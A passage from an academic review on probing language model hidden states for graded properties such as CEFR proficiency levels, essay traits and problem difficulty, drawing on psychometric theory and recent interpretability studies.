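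The number of abilities that make up language proficiency may depend on how far learners have progressed. *An Empirical Contribution to the Identification of Second Language Skills* tested 547 students at teacher training schools. The results did not clearly support either one ability or several, but the students' level was related to how clearly their skills could be distinguished. A probe trained on all levels from A1 to C2 may therefore be measuring a property whose make-up changes along the scale.

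### Complexity, accuracy and fluency

A third tradition describes the complexity, accuracy and fluency of learners' performance instead of the knowledge behind it. Complexity is how elaborate and varied the language is, accuracy is freedom from errors, and fluency is ease and speed of production. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan cite Housen and Kuiken's 2009 article on the three when they describe proficiency as multidimensional.

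Researchers once assumed that complexity, accuracy and fluency would improve together. According to *Complexity, Accuracy, and Fluency*, they now accept that each has several facets and that the relations between the three need not be linear. Complexity is the most disputed, partly because the word is used for different things, including the order in which learners master structures. In *Complexity and Difficulty in SLA*, Bulte, Housen and Pallotti report that one of the usual explanations for the field's inconclusive results is that measures have proliferated with little attention to their construct validity.

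This tradition is attractive for probing because a program can count many of the relevant features in a text. Fluency is an exception, because a finished letter shows how much the learner wrote but not how long it took or where the learner got stuck. The tradition's measures also overlap with surface baselines. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's baseline used text length, average sentence length and average word length. Sentence length is a crude measure of complexity, so the baseline captures a little of proficiency along with the shortcuts it is supposed to represent.

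### Doubts about the CEFR scale

The CEFR doesn't settle which of these accounts is right. The language-testing researcher Glenn Fulcher objects that its levels order descriptions of ability by how teachers perceived them and aren't based on a theory of how people learn languages. The applied linguist Jan Hulstijn points out that the framework describes both how much learners can do and how well they do it, and he questions the assumption that the two rise together.

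Hulstijn distinguishes a core of proficiency, made up of linguistic knowledge and quick access to it, from a periphery that includes interaction, communication strategies and knowledge of different types of text. In the CEFR's descriptions of writing, much of the difference between B1 and C1 lies in organisation and how well the text suits its reader, which Hulstijn would largely assign to the periphery. A probe could therefore distinguish B1 from C1 accurately while detecting little of Hulstijn's core.

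### A cause or a composite

Whatever its components are, proficiency could be either their latent cause or a composite of them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, illustrate the difference with dominance, a personality trait, and socioeconomic status. Dominant people tend to agree with statements such as "I would make a good military leader", and dominance is a latent cause because it is supposed to produce those answers. Socioeconomic status is a composite that researchers put together from income, education and neighbourhood, and it need not exist apart from them. A pay rise raises a person's status, for example, but is not caused by the rise in status. Models with a latent cause are usually called "reflective", and models with a composite are called "formative".

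If proficiency is a latent cause, a learner's verb endings become more accurate and their vocabulary wider because their proficiency has grown. If it is a composite, mastering the verb endings is part of what makes the learner more proficient. A correlation between grammar and vocabulary fits either view, because learners who study longer will usually improve at both.

A single latent cause does leave a statistical trace, called local independence: among people with the same amount of it, the indicators no longer correlate. In the simplest model, two traits that correlate with the cause at λ₁ and λ₂ correlate with each other at

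r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂

Suppose grammar, vocabulary, organisation and tone correlate with general proficiency at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Grammar and vocabulary should then correlate at 0.72, and organisation and tone at 0.42. The product of these two correlations is 0.302, and the other two ways of pairing the four traits must give the same product (0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56). A composite need not show this pattern, because its parts may be unrelated.

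Even if test scores fit a standard latent variable model perfectly, that would not prove that the underlying cause exists. Borsboom and colleagues mention a demonstration in which people tossed coins, a researcher scored the tosses as test answers, and the results fit such a model perfectly. They also note that one continuous variable produces the same means and correlations as two discrete types of people, so means and correlations can't establish that the variable comes in degrees.

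Principal components analysis can't test for a latent cause, because it builds composites from the data (Borsboom, 2006). Personality researchers had used it to find five components and described them as biologically based tendencies, which the analysis alone could not justify. For the same reason, if the largest component of a model's hidden states ordered learners' texts from A1 to C2, that would not establish that a single ability had produced the texts.

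### What to look for in hidden states

Inferring a latent cause, such as general language ability, would help a language model predict the next words. If correct verb endings early in a letter are a sign of that ability, they also suggest that varied vocabulary will follow. A researcher who holds this view should look for one variable in the hidden states that predicts every trait, including traits not used to find it. The traits should show little remaining correlation once that variable is held fixed, and changing it should change grammar, vocabulary and organisation together.

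If proficiency is a composite, the model has a use for the parts but little reason to add them up, unless someone asks it for a mark. The researcher should then expect to find only the parts, with the rule for weighing them in the examiners' practice. But a linear probe could succeed all the same. Suppose that u₁·h gives the quality of the grammar, u₂·h the vocabulary and u₃·h the organisation, and that examiners weigh them at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then

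level = 0.5(u₁·h) + 0.3(u₂·h) + 0.2(u₃·h) = (0.5u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.2u₃)·h

The expression in the last pair of brackets is a single direction, so the probe will find it and predict the level perfectly even if no part of the model computes the sum. A direction that predicts CEFR levels is therefore compatible with both views, and whether real models represent the traits separately remains to be tested.

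Changing the examiners' weights could distinguish the two views. If proficiency is a composite of separate traits and a second examination board gave most weight to organisation, the direction for the first board's composite would predict the second board's levels less well, and a new probe would have to tilt towards u₃. If a common variable dominates all three traits, it would predict both boards' levels about equally well. The Aptis results suggest that grammar and vocabulary are close to the common-variable case, at least when multiple-choice questions measure them. They provide no information about organisation or tone.

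Borsboom and colleagues argue that a latent variable that explains differences between people need not describe any process within one person. This also complicates steering, because probes learn from differences between writers. Even a good direction from A2 to B2 may not match how any one learner progresses, so steering along it could produce a text that resembles the average B2 text but not what that learner would write at the next stage.

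### From the learner to the probe score

Between a learner's proficiency and a probe's score there are several steps:

proficiency → a text on one occasion → an examiner's label → the probe's weights → a score for a new text

Factors other than proficiency can affect each step. The learner may know a lot about the topic, and the examiner may be strict. In some corpora, the label is based on the writer's course rather than the text.

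A probe trained on these labels treats random and systematic errors differently. Minimizing squared errors pushes its prediction towards the average label of texts with a given hidden state. Since each label is the true level plus an error,

average label given h = average true level given h + average error given h

Examiners' errors that are unrelated to the text average out to zero over enough texts. But if examiners tend to rate long letters half a level too high, the probe learns to overrate them too. It will then score better on new labels from the same examiners than it would if it rated long letters correctly.

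Random errors cause trouble mainly in the evaluation, where they make a probe look worse than it is. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that does not come from random error. It equals the correlation one would expect between two equally good, independent measurements of the same people. If random errors in the labels and the probe scores are independent, the attenuation formula gives the correlation a researcher will observe:

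observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of labels × reliability of probe scores)

If the true correlation is 0.90 and the reliabilities are 0.80 for the labels and 0.90 for the probe scores, the observed correlation is 0.90 × √0.72, or about 0.76. Even a perfect probe could not correlate with these labels above √0.80, or 0.89. Averaging the ratings of two independent examiners would raise the reliability of the labels to 2 × 0.80 / (1 + 0.80) = 0.89 and the observed correlation to about 0.80, with no change to the probe. The correlation of 0.88 between grammar and vocabulary in Dunn and McCray's data is an estimate for the underlying abilities, with random error in the answers removed, so the raw scores would correlate less.

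The condition of independent errors often fails in probing studies, because the probe score and the examiner's mark come from the same letter. A learner who was lucky with the topic may get too high a level from both, which raises the observed correlation. The formula fits better when the label and the probe score come from different texts by the same learner. Using the formula in reverse, by dividing 0.76 by √0.72 to recover 0.90, is also risky. If the examiner's marks and the probe scores are both too high for long letters, part of the 0.76 is shared bias, and the correction enlarges that too. The formula also doesn't apply directly to QWK, although unreliable labels lower QWK as well.

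### Two learners at B1

Ana writes a long, flowing letter with ambitious sentences and many errors. Ben writes a short letter in simple sentences with hardly a mistake. The examiners put both at B1. In this invented example, each aspect gets a mark from 1 to 6, and 3 corresponds to B1:

| | Complexity | Accuracy | Fluency | Equal weights | Accuracy counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
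| Ben | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

If proficiency is a single ability, Ana and Ben have the same amount of it, and their letters differ only by chance or personal style. That becomes hard to believe if the same differences appear in letter after letter. Bachman's framework explains the differences more easily, since Ana may make up for her weak grammar in how she organises a text and suits it to her reader. A model with a general ability and smaller specific ones can also explain them, because two people may have the same general ability but differ in the specific ones.

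If proficiency is a composite, Ana and Ben are both at B1 only under the examiners' weights. When accuracy counts double, Ben is a full level ahead. By the standard of Borsboom and colleagues, the accuracy marks could then be a valid measure of accuracy, but the overall level would have no single attribute to measure. Cronbach and Meehl's approach could still support the label. If Ana and Ben cope about equally well in jobs that call for B1, that is some evidence that the label is valid, and if Ben copes far better, the theory behind it needs revising.

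Pairs like this don't disprove a latent cause, however. Examiners weigh strengths against weaknesses, so the B1 group will include learners whose accuracy makes up for weak fluency, and vice versa, even if the two traits rise together across learners as a whole. Someone who studied only B1 texts could easily conclude that accuracy and fluency are unrelated.

A probe that predicts 3 for both letters matches the examiners, but the letters' hidden states may have little else in common. Comparing Ana's and Ben's next letters would be more informative. Suppose Ana corrects her verb endings and nothing else. If the probe weighs separate parts of proficiency, her predicted score should rise in proportion to the weight on accuracy. If it reads a common variable, her score should rise only as far as the better endings change the model's overall estimate of her ability, which the rest of her letter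 may already have determined.

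## Graded properties: order, spacing and shape

Ana and Ben both received a 3, which the calculations so far have used as a point on a scale. The CEFR levels can be numbered 1 to 6, but the steps between them may not be equal in the way centimetres are, either in the examiners' marks or in a model's hidden states.

### Order, spacing and values in between

A property is graded in the full sense if it meets three conditions:

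1. It has an order. For any two cases, one has more of the property or they are equal, and these comparisons are consistent with one another.
2. Its spacing is meaningful. It makes sense to ask whether the step from B1 to B2 is larger than the step from A1 to A2.
3. It has values between the labelled grades. Some writers are better than a typical B1 writer and worse than a typical B2 writer.

Height meets all three conditions. Military ranks meet only the first, since a captain outranks a lieutenant but nobody is a third of the way from one to the other. CEFR levels have an order, and the Council of Europe compares them to a rainbow, which implies values in between. Nobody has established how far apart the levels are.

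A model's hidden states can also have an order without equal spacing. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) studied how GPT-2 represents the years 1900 to 1999. The years lay along a winding curve, and their order along it matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99, a measure that compares order but not spacing. Recent years were further apart. The spacing fitted a scale on which a year's position is log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is log(30/20) = 0.41 units long, and the decade from 1900 to 1910 is log(119/109) = 0.09 units long.

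Modell and colleagues tried the logarithmic scale after equal spacing failed to fit, so its good fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it. They could test the spacing only because the calendar gives an independent measure of the distance between years, and no such measure exists for CEFR levels.

### Borderline cases

A property is fuzzy if it has borderline cases on which competent judges differ even when they have all the relevant information. Many graded properties give rise to fuzzy categories, but a property can be graded without being fuzzy. Height in centimetres is an example, although the category "tall" is fuzzy. Similarly, examiners could agree on how to rank a hundred letters from worst to best and still disagree about where B1 ends and B2 begins.

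The labels in learner corpora can hide this distinction. In two of the nine corpora that Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan used, one of Arabic essays and one of English essays, each label is the rounded average of three raters' scores. If two raters give an essay B1 and the third gives it B2, the average is 3.33, counting B1 as 3 and B2 as 4, and the corpus records B1. The essay may lie a third of the way from B1 to B2, or the raters may draw the boundary in different places. Finer marks would help distinguish the two cases, because three raters who all call the essay a strong B1 agree that it has an intermediate value.

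### What each kind of probe assumes

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan trained five kinds of probe, which make different assumptions about how the levels lie in the space of hidden states:

| Probe | Order of levels | Spacing of levels | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Given by the numbers 1, 2, 3… | Equal steps | One direction |
| Ordinal regression | Given | Learned from the data | One direction |
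| Logistic regression | None | None | A separate direction for each level |
| Neural regression | Given by the numbers 1, 2, 3… | Equal steps in the output | A path that may curve |
| Neural classification | None | None | Clusters of any shape |

A probe can succeed even if its assumption of equal spacing is false. Suppose that A1, A2 and B1 texts lie at positions 0, 1 and 4 along some direction, so that the second step is three times as long as the first. A linear regression trained on the labels 1, 2 and 3 will predict 1.2, 1.7 and 3.1. These predictions round to the correct levels and correlate with the labels at 0.96.

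Ordinal regression drops the assumption of equal steps. It computes a score w·h, as the linear probe does, and learns a threshold θₖ between each level k and the next. In the most common version,

P(level ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₖ − w·h)))

Suppose the threshold between A2 and B1 is 1, the one between B1 and B2 is 2, and the one between B2 and C1 is 5, and a text scores 3. The probability that it is at A2 or below is 0.12, at B1 or below 0.27, and at B2 or below 0.88. Subtracting neighbouring values gives a probability of 0.15 for B1 and 0.61 for B2. The intervals between thresholds can have any width, as *Ordinal Regression as Structured Classification* (2019) points out, and here B1 is one unit wide and B2 is three.

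The width of an interval in this model depends on how predictable the labels are, so the width of the B2 interval doesn't show that learners need three times as much progress to get through B2. If examiners confused neighbouring levels less often, all the intervals would widen without any change in the learners. Ordinal regression also can't establish that a continuous property exists, because continuity is one of its assumptions. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives the model from a continuous variable that has been cut into categories.

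Logistic regression computes a score for each level and predicts the level with the highest score. It can separate levels that form unconnected clusters, but it can also separate levels that lie along a single line. For example, if s is a text's position on the line, and the scores are 0 for A1, s − 1 for A2 and 2s − 3 for B1, the probe predicts A1 when s is below 1, A2 when s is between 1 and 2, and B1 when s is above 2. The probe can therefore be highly accurate whether the model represents the levels as a scale or as unrelated categories.

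Neural regression can map each point on a curved path through the hidden states to a single number. It can also stretch or compress that path to match its equally spaced training labels, so its output doesn't reveal the spacing in the hidden states.

### Lines, circles and curves

The assumption that a property corresponds to one direction comes from the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide it into two claims. One is that each concept has a single direction. The other is that a hidden state is a sum of such directions,

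h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

where v₁ is the direction for the first concept, f₁ is its strength, and most of the strengths are zero for any given text.

Engels and colleagues also treat a model's representation as a sum of concepts, but they argue that a concept can occupy a small space of two or more dimensions rather than a single direction. They count a concept as truly multidimensional only if it can't be split into independent parts, as a location might be into latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog.

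Engels and colleagues' main example is the days of the week, which lie in a circle in several models. A straight line from Monday to Sunday would put those two neighboring days farthest apart. When they moved a hidden state to a different day on the circle, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed their answers to match on questions such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 has a similar circle but answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly, so having the circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

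Engels and colleagues also looked for values between the days. In Mistral 7B, the hidden state for "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than the one for "very late on Monday" did. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that interpretation, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found evidence against it. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the hidden state by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. They then steered the model as it completed sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the hidden state halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute. Moving it the same distance along a separate early-versus-late direction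 changed the predicted time by one to two hours.

When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the hidden states still stayed near one day or the other instead of filling the gap between them. As the two days became equally likely, the states moved towards the centre of the circle. A letter that could be B1 or B2 may likewise have a hidden state that is not halfway between those of typical B1 and B2 letters. Days of the week are discrete, though, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether continuous properties, such as colour, behave the same way.

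The length of a line of text has many more values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last line break. A linear probe on the hidden states after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variance in that number. Yet the average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a curve that twists through about six dimensions.

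A linear probe can read a graded property even when the model represents it along a curve. On a spiral staircase, for example, height rises with every step, so it is a good measure of how far someone has climbed. A linear probe can read that height without detecting the turns.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model arranges the counts along a curve because 150 counts on a straight line would either require extremely long vectors for the highest counts or leave neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart. A curve through several dimensions avoids both problems. It also lets the model detect when the current count is close to the line width, by rotating the curve for one against the curve for the other. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the six-dimensional part of the hidden state with the average for another count, the model changed its decision about whether to break the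 line.

A linear probe's success therefore doesn't show that a property lies on a straight line. This matters for steering, because if the property lies on a curve, a long push along the probe's direction would move the model's activations off that curve. Proficiency has only six levels to distinguish, so a model may be less likely to represent it along a curve.

A shape that fits part of a scale may not fit the rest. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), an idealised helix explained 69% of the variation in a model's hidden states for character counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300. Since most learner texts are at A2 to B2, a curve fitted to them could describe C2 texts poorly.

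### The difficulty of problems

The difficulty of a mathematical problem resembles proficiency in several ways. It comes in degrees, and researchers infer it from how people perform. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates it from records of who solved which problems. In the simplest version,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability and b is the problem's difficulty. When the two are equal, the person has an even chance. The estimates of b can take any value, so they also distinguish problems that a teacher would put in the same grade.

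Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict problems' difficulty scores. They used 500 problems from each of three sets: AMC, a mathematics competition for school students; Codeforces, a programming competition; and GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems. The AMC and Codeforces scores come from human performance, and the GSM8K scores come from language models' performance.

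| Problem set | Source of difficulty scores | Best rank correlation | Reduction in the gap to 1 for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | Humans | 0.88 | 10% |
| Codeforces | Humans | 0.81 | 14% |
| GSM8K | Language models | 0.58 | 4.5% |

The last column comes from the curves that Lugoloobi and Russell fitted to probe performance against model size. Size matters little for AMC, where a model with half a billion parameters already reached 0.84, but more for Codeforces, where the same model reached only 0.57. Because the correlations compare ranks, they are evidence that the models encode an order of difficulty, but not evidence about how far apart the difficulty levels are.

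Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode human difficulty better than model difficulty. But the human and model difficulty labels they compare are for different sets of problems. If GSM8K problems are all fairly easy, for instance, their difficulty varies less, which would lower the correlation whether the scores came from humans or models.

A follow-up removed this confound. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used AMC problems for both comparisons, with scores from students and with each model's own success rate. They also trained a baseline that sees only which words a problem contains, with more weight on rare words. The table gives rank correlations:

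| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: words | Own success: probe | Own success: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

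Human difficulty is still easier to decode than the model's own success when the problems are the same, partly because it is easier to predict from the words alone. The probes improve on the word baseline by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's success. This comparison is rough because improvement is harder near the top of the scale, but it does not suggest that the hidden states add more information about human difficulty than about the model's success.

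Noise in the success rates also lowers the correlations. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated GPT-OSS's success from five attempts per problem, so a problem it solves half the time could easily come out at 20% or 80%. They used 50 attempts per problem for the Qwen models, where the gap between human difficulty and the models' own success is smaller but still substantial. Neural-network probes predicted human difficulty no better than linear ones, so there is no sign that the linear probes missed a curved relationship.

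Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by pushing its hidden states along the probe's direction while it solved competition problems. Pushing towards "easy" raised its accuracy on problems of every difficulty, and pushing towards "hard" mostly lowered it. One might also infer from this that the model reasons better when it represents a problem as easy.

A simpler explanation is that steering towards "easy" may help mainly by stopping repetition, which a direction unrelated to difficulty might do just as well. In Lugoloobi and Russell's own example, the model without steering repeated a fragment of a word until it ran out of space. With the strongest steering towards "easy", it wrote some code and gave the correct answer. Across most problems, this steering made the output shorter and increased the amount of code. A researcher could test this explanation by steering equally far along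 random directions, or by counting only the problems on which the unsteered model finished its answer. Lugoloobi and Russell acknowledge that the effect may be specific to this model.

They also followed the same model as it was trained with reinforcement learning, which here rewarded correct final answers. Its accuracy on a standard set of competition problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. Probes for AMC difficulty stayed as accurate or improved, while probes for GSM8K difficulty lost up to half their performance in the early and middle layers. The model was more accurate at the steps where the AMC probe was better, even after adjusting for the general trend over training. This link is less certain than its reported significance (p < 0.001) implies, because all the measurements come from a single training run, and neighbouring steps in a run resemble each other. The difference in how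 the AMC and GSM8K probes changed also can't be attributed to who supplied the difficulty scores, because the problem sets differ here too.

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, provide some evidence about spacing. They trained a linear regression probe on mathematical problems with difficulty labels. On new problems from levels 3 to 9, its average predictions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were 2.7, 3.5, 5.0, 5.6, 6.8, 7.6 and 9.6. The predictions rise with each level, but the steps vary from 0.6 to 2.0, even though training pushed the probe towards equal steps of 1. The unevenness could come from the model or from the labels. The probe also placed GSM8K problems below the others, as expected for school arithmetic, but a probe that detected the style of competition problems might do the same.

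Lee and colleagues then looked for attention heads, the parallel units within an attention step, that specialise in difficulty. They strengthened some heads and weakened others to make hard problems look easier, and measured the effect with a separately trained probe. In a DeepSeek model, the predicted difficulty fell by 0.65, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen heads. In Qwen, it fell by 0.14, less than the 0.37 for random heads, so the evidence for specialised heads depends on the model.

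### Six separable classes

Bloom's taxonomy sorts educational tasks into six levels of cognitive demand: Remember, Understand, Apply, Analyze, Evaluate and Create. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, collected 1,128 questions, 188 at each level, and trained logistic regression probes on four models. The probes reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing and 73% for a classifier given only the words.

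That result shows that the classes are separable, but not that the model orders them on a scale. A probe could separate questions about six animal species just as well, and that would not show that the model had ranked the species.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli cite the errors as evidence of order, since most were between neighbouring levels, such as Analyze and Evaluate. The main exception was confusion between Apply and Create, which are three levels apart, perhaps because both kinds of question are often phrased as instructions. They infer a continuous structure from this pattern but leave open whether the levels have an overall order.

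Inconsistent labels could produce the same pattern even if the hidden states had no order. Suppose the six levels form unordered clusters, and annotators sometimes label a Remember question as Understand. If the probe assigns that question to the Remember cluster, this counts as an error between neighbours. Raimondi and Gabbrielli note that people find neighbouring levels hard to distinguish consistently. The word classifier's errors were more scattered, but it was also weaker, so it would have added more mistakes of its own to those caused by the labels.

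Their two other experiments leave the same gap. They found that the average hidden states of neighbouring levels moved further apart in deeper layers, but they did not check whether levels that are not neighbours were further apart still, as a scale requires. They also pushed hidden states towards the average for Create, which raised the probe's predicted level by 1 to 1.5 on average. The average would also rise if the clusters were unordered and some questions jumped straight from Remember to Create. If the levels formed a scale, each question would pass through the levels in between as the push got stronger.

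### Leaving out a grade

A direct test of order is to train a probe without one of the grades and check where that grade falls. *Fresh in memory* (2025) gives an example from another subject. It trains a model further in six stages, each on different data, and tests whether the model's hidden states reflect the stage at which it learned something. The direction was calculated from the difference between the first and last stages only, yet the average hidden states for all six stages lined up.

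Unordered clusters can pass a test that leaves out B1 and checks whether the probe places it between A2 and B2. Suppose five proficiency levels, numbered 1 to 5, form clusters that are all equally far from one another. If a linear probe is trained on four of them, nothing in the training data distinguishes the fifth, so the probe predicts the average of the training labels. When the missing level is 3, that average is (1 + 2 + 4 + 5) / 4 = 3, which is the correct label.

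Leaving out each level in turn removes the ambiguity. With equal numbers of texts at each level and a small ridge penalty, the idealised predictions are:

| Level left out | Evenly spaced line | Five unordered clusters |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (1) | 1 | 3.5 |
| A2 (2) | 2 | 3.25 |
| B1 (3) | 3 | 3 |
| B2 (4) | 4 | 2.75 |
| C1 and C2 (5) | 5 | 2.5 |

The ends of the scale are the most informative levels to leave out of training. If the hidden states represent proficiency levels in order, a probe trained without C1 or C2 texts should place those texts above B2. If the levels are only separate clusters, it will place them near the middle of the scale. Uneven spacing between levels would change the numbers in the second column but not their order.

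The wording of the prompt can affect how well a probe recovers order. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) reports on models that process images as well as text. On the dataset with the weakest signal, stating the scale and the answer format in the prompt raised a linear probe's rank correlation from between 0.26 and 0.37 to about 0.76. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan began each input with an instruction to assess the text's CEFR level. Running their test with and without that instruction would show whether the model also represents the order of the levels when it reads a text without being asked to assess it.

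Values between the grades need a further test, which some existing corpora may allow. Where the labels are rounded averages of three raters' scores, a researcher could train a probe on the rounded levels and then compare letters labelled B1. The probe should score letters with an average of 3.33 higher than those with an average of 2.67. Another of Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's corpora contains 500 English essays that 37 judges compared in pairs. The corpus's creators converted the resulting ranking to CEFR levels. A probe trained only on the levels should also predict the ranking within each level.

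A difference in average scores would not be enough, however. If most of the letters averaging 3.33 were in a B1 cluster and the rest in a B2 cluster, their average score would also lie between the two. The researcher would have to check whether individual scores fall between the clusters.

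## Multidimensional properties: one direction or several

Testing whether B1 falls between A2 and B2 treats proficiency as a single scale. But writers at the same point on that scale can differ, as Ana and Ben do, and a model may represent the components of proficiency separately.

### What a single score leaves out

A property is multidimensional if its components can vary separately, so that one number loses information about it. A complex property can still be one-dimensional. The speed of a car depends on hundreds of parts, but one number describes it fully. The size of a box is multidimensional, because two boxes that each hold 24 litres can have different heights and widths. The components may still be correlated, as height and weight are in people. Under Engels and colleagues' stricter definition, a proficiency made up of separate traits would count as several one-dimensional concepts.

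Take two invented essays, with marks from 1 to 6:

| | Grammar | Vocabulary | Holistic score (average) | Grammar minus vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | +3 |
| David | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | −3 |

Both marks can be recovered from their average and their difference, but the holistic score keeps only the average. The loss depends on the correlation r between the marks. If both marks have the same spread, the average accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the total variation and the difference accounts for the rest, (1 − r)/2. The holistic score therefore leaves out 25% of the variation at r = 0.5 and 10% at r = 0.8.

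Examiners can avoid this loss with analytic scoring, which gives each trait its own mark. In *Can GPT-4 do L2 analytic assessment?*, Bannò, Vydana and colleagues (2024) point out that holistic scoring typically assumes that all aspects of proficiency develop at the same pace, while analytic scoring allows for learners like Carla and David.

### Three possible structures

Suppose the part of a hidden state that concerns writing quality is

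h = x·a + y·b

where x is the quality of the grammar, y is the quality of the vocabulary, and a and b are the directions in which the model encodes them. The angle between a and b separates three possible structures. Researchers usually express such an angle as a cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Structure | Cosine of a and b | What the hidden states contain |
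|---|---|---|
| One general quality direction | 1 | Only the sum of x and y, so Carla and David look the same |
| Separate trait directions | 0 | Both traits, on axes that do not interfere |
| A shared subspace with overlapping traits | Between 0 and 1 | Both traits, with much of their variation along a common axis |

A linear probe can separate the traits even when their directions overlap. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. Carla's hidden state is 5a + 2b = (6.2, 1.6), and David's is 2a + 5b = (5, 4). A probe with weights (1, −0.75) gives 6.2 − 1.2 = 5 for Carla and 5 − 3 = 2 for David, which are their grammar marks. However, these weights magnify random variation in the hidden state 1.25 times as much as if the directions were perpendicular. At a cosine of 0.98, the factor would be about 5.

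The overlapping structure is closest to Dunn and McCray's best-fitting model of the Aptis answers. A single direction would be consistent with proficiency being a latent cause, and separate directions would be consistent with it being a composite, although a language model need not organise its hidden states the way psychologists organise test scores.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists have a standard way to test whether two measures capture two different traits. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, require both convergent and discriminant evidence. Evidence is convergent when independent methods of measuring the same trait agree, and discriminant when a measure does not correlate too highly with measures of other traits. Both are necessary because every test is a "trait-method unit", whose scores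 depend partly on the trait and partly on the method used to measure it.

One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The test was unreliable, which explains some of the gap. But anyone who had only the classmates' ratings might have concluded that courteous children are nearly always honest, when much of the correlation could have come from the rating method.

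Campbell and Fiske's criteria carry over to a grammar probe as follows:

1. The probe's scores should correlate substantially with an independent measure of grammar, such as another examiner's marks for a different text by the same learner.
2. That correlation should be higher than the probe's correlation with an independent measure of vocabulary.
3. It should also be higher than the correlation between the grammar probe and a vocabulary probe.
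4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whether probes or examiners measure them.

Suppose a researcher trains the two probes and finds these correlations with independent marks:

| | Grammar marks | Vocabulary marks |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar probe | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Vocabulary probe | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Each probe predicts the other trait almost as well as its own, so the 0.70 and 0.69 alone don't establish two successful trait probes. If the two probes also correlate at 0.95, they fail the third criterion badly.

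They may still detect some difference between the traits. The most direct check is whether the difference between the probes' scores predicts the difference between the marks. If the grammar and vocabulary marks correlate at 0.75 and all four scores have the same spread, the correlation between the two differences is

(0.70 − 0.66 − 0.65 + 0.69) / √(2(1 − 0.95) × 2(1 − 0.75)) = 0.08 / √0.05 = 0.36

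This correlation is low, but the reliability of the marks limits how high it could be. When two marks each have reliability ρ and correlate at r, their difference has a reliability of (ρ − r)/(1 − r). With ρ = 0.85 and r = 0.75 that is 0.40, so even two perfect probes could reach only √0.40, or 0.63. Differences between traits are hard to detect because subtracting one mark from the other removes most of the reliable variation, which the marks share, but keeps the examiners' errors.

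### Essay traits on unseen writing tasks

*Activations as Features* (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed probing study of separate writing traits. It uses ASAP, a collection of essays written by American students in grades 7 to 10 for eight writing tasks. The students are mostly native speakers, so the study concerns essay quality rather than second-language proficiency. Two tasks came with trait marks, and *ASAP++* (Mathias and Bhattacharyya, 2018) supplied them for the other six.

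Chi and colleagues gave each model the writing task, the essay and an instruction to evaluate the essay on one trait. They recorded each attention head's output at the final token. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so it needed 1,024 ridge regression probes, each with a 128-number vector as input. They trained the probes on seven tasks and tested them on the eighth, rotating the held-out task. The table gives QWK for the best earlier system, KAES, and for some of the probes. "Conventions" covers grammar, spelling and punctuation.

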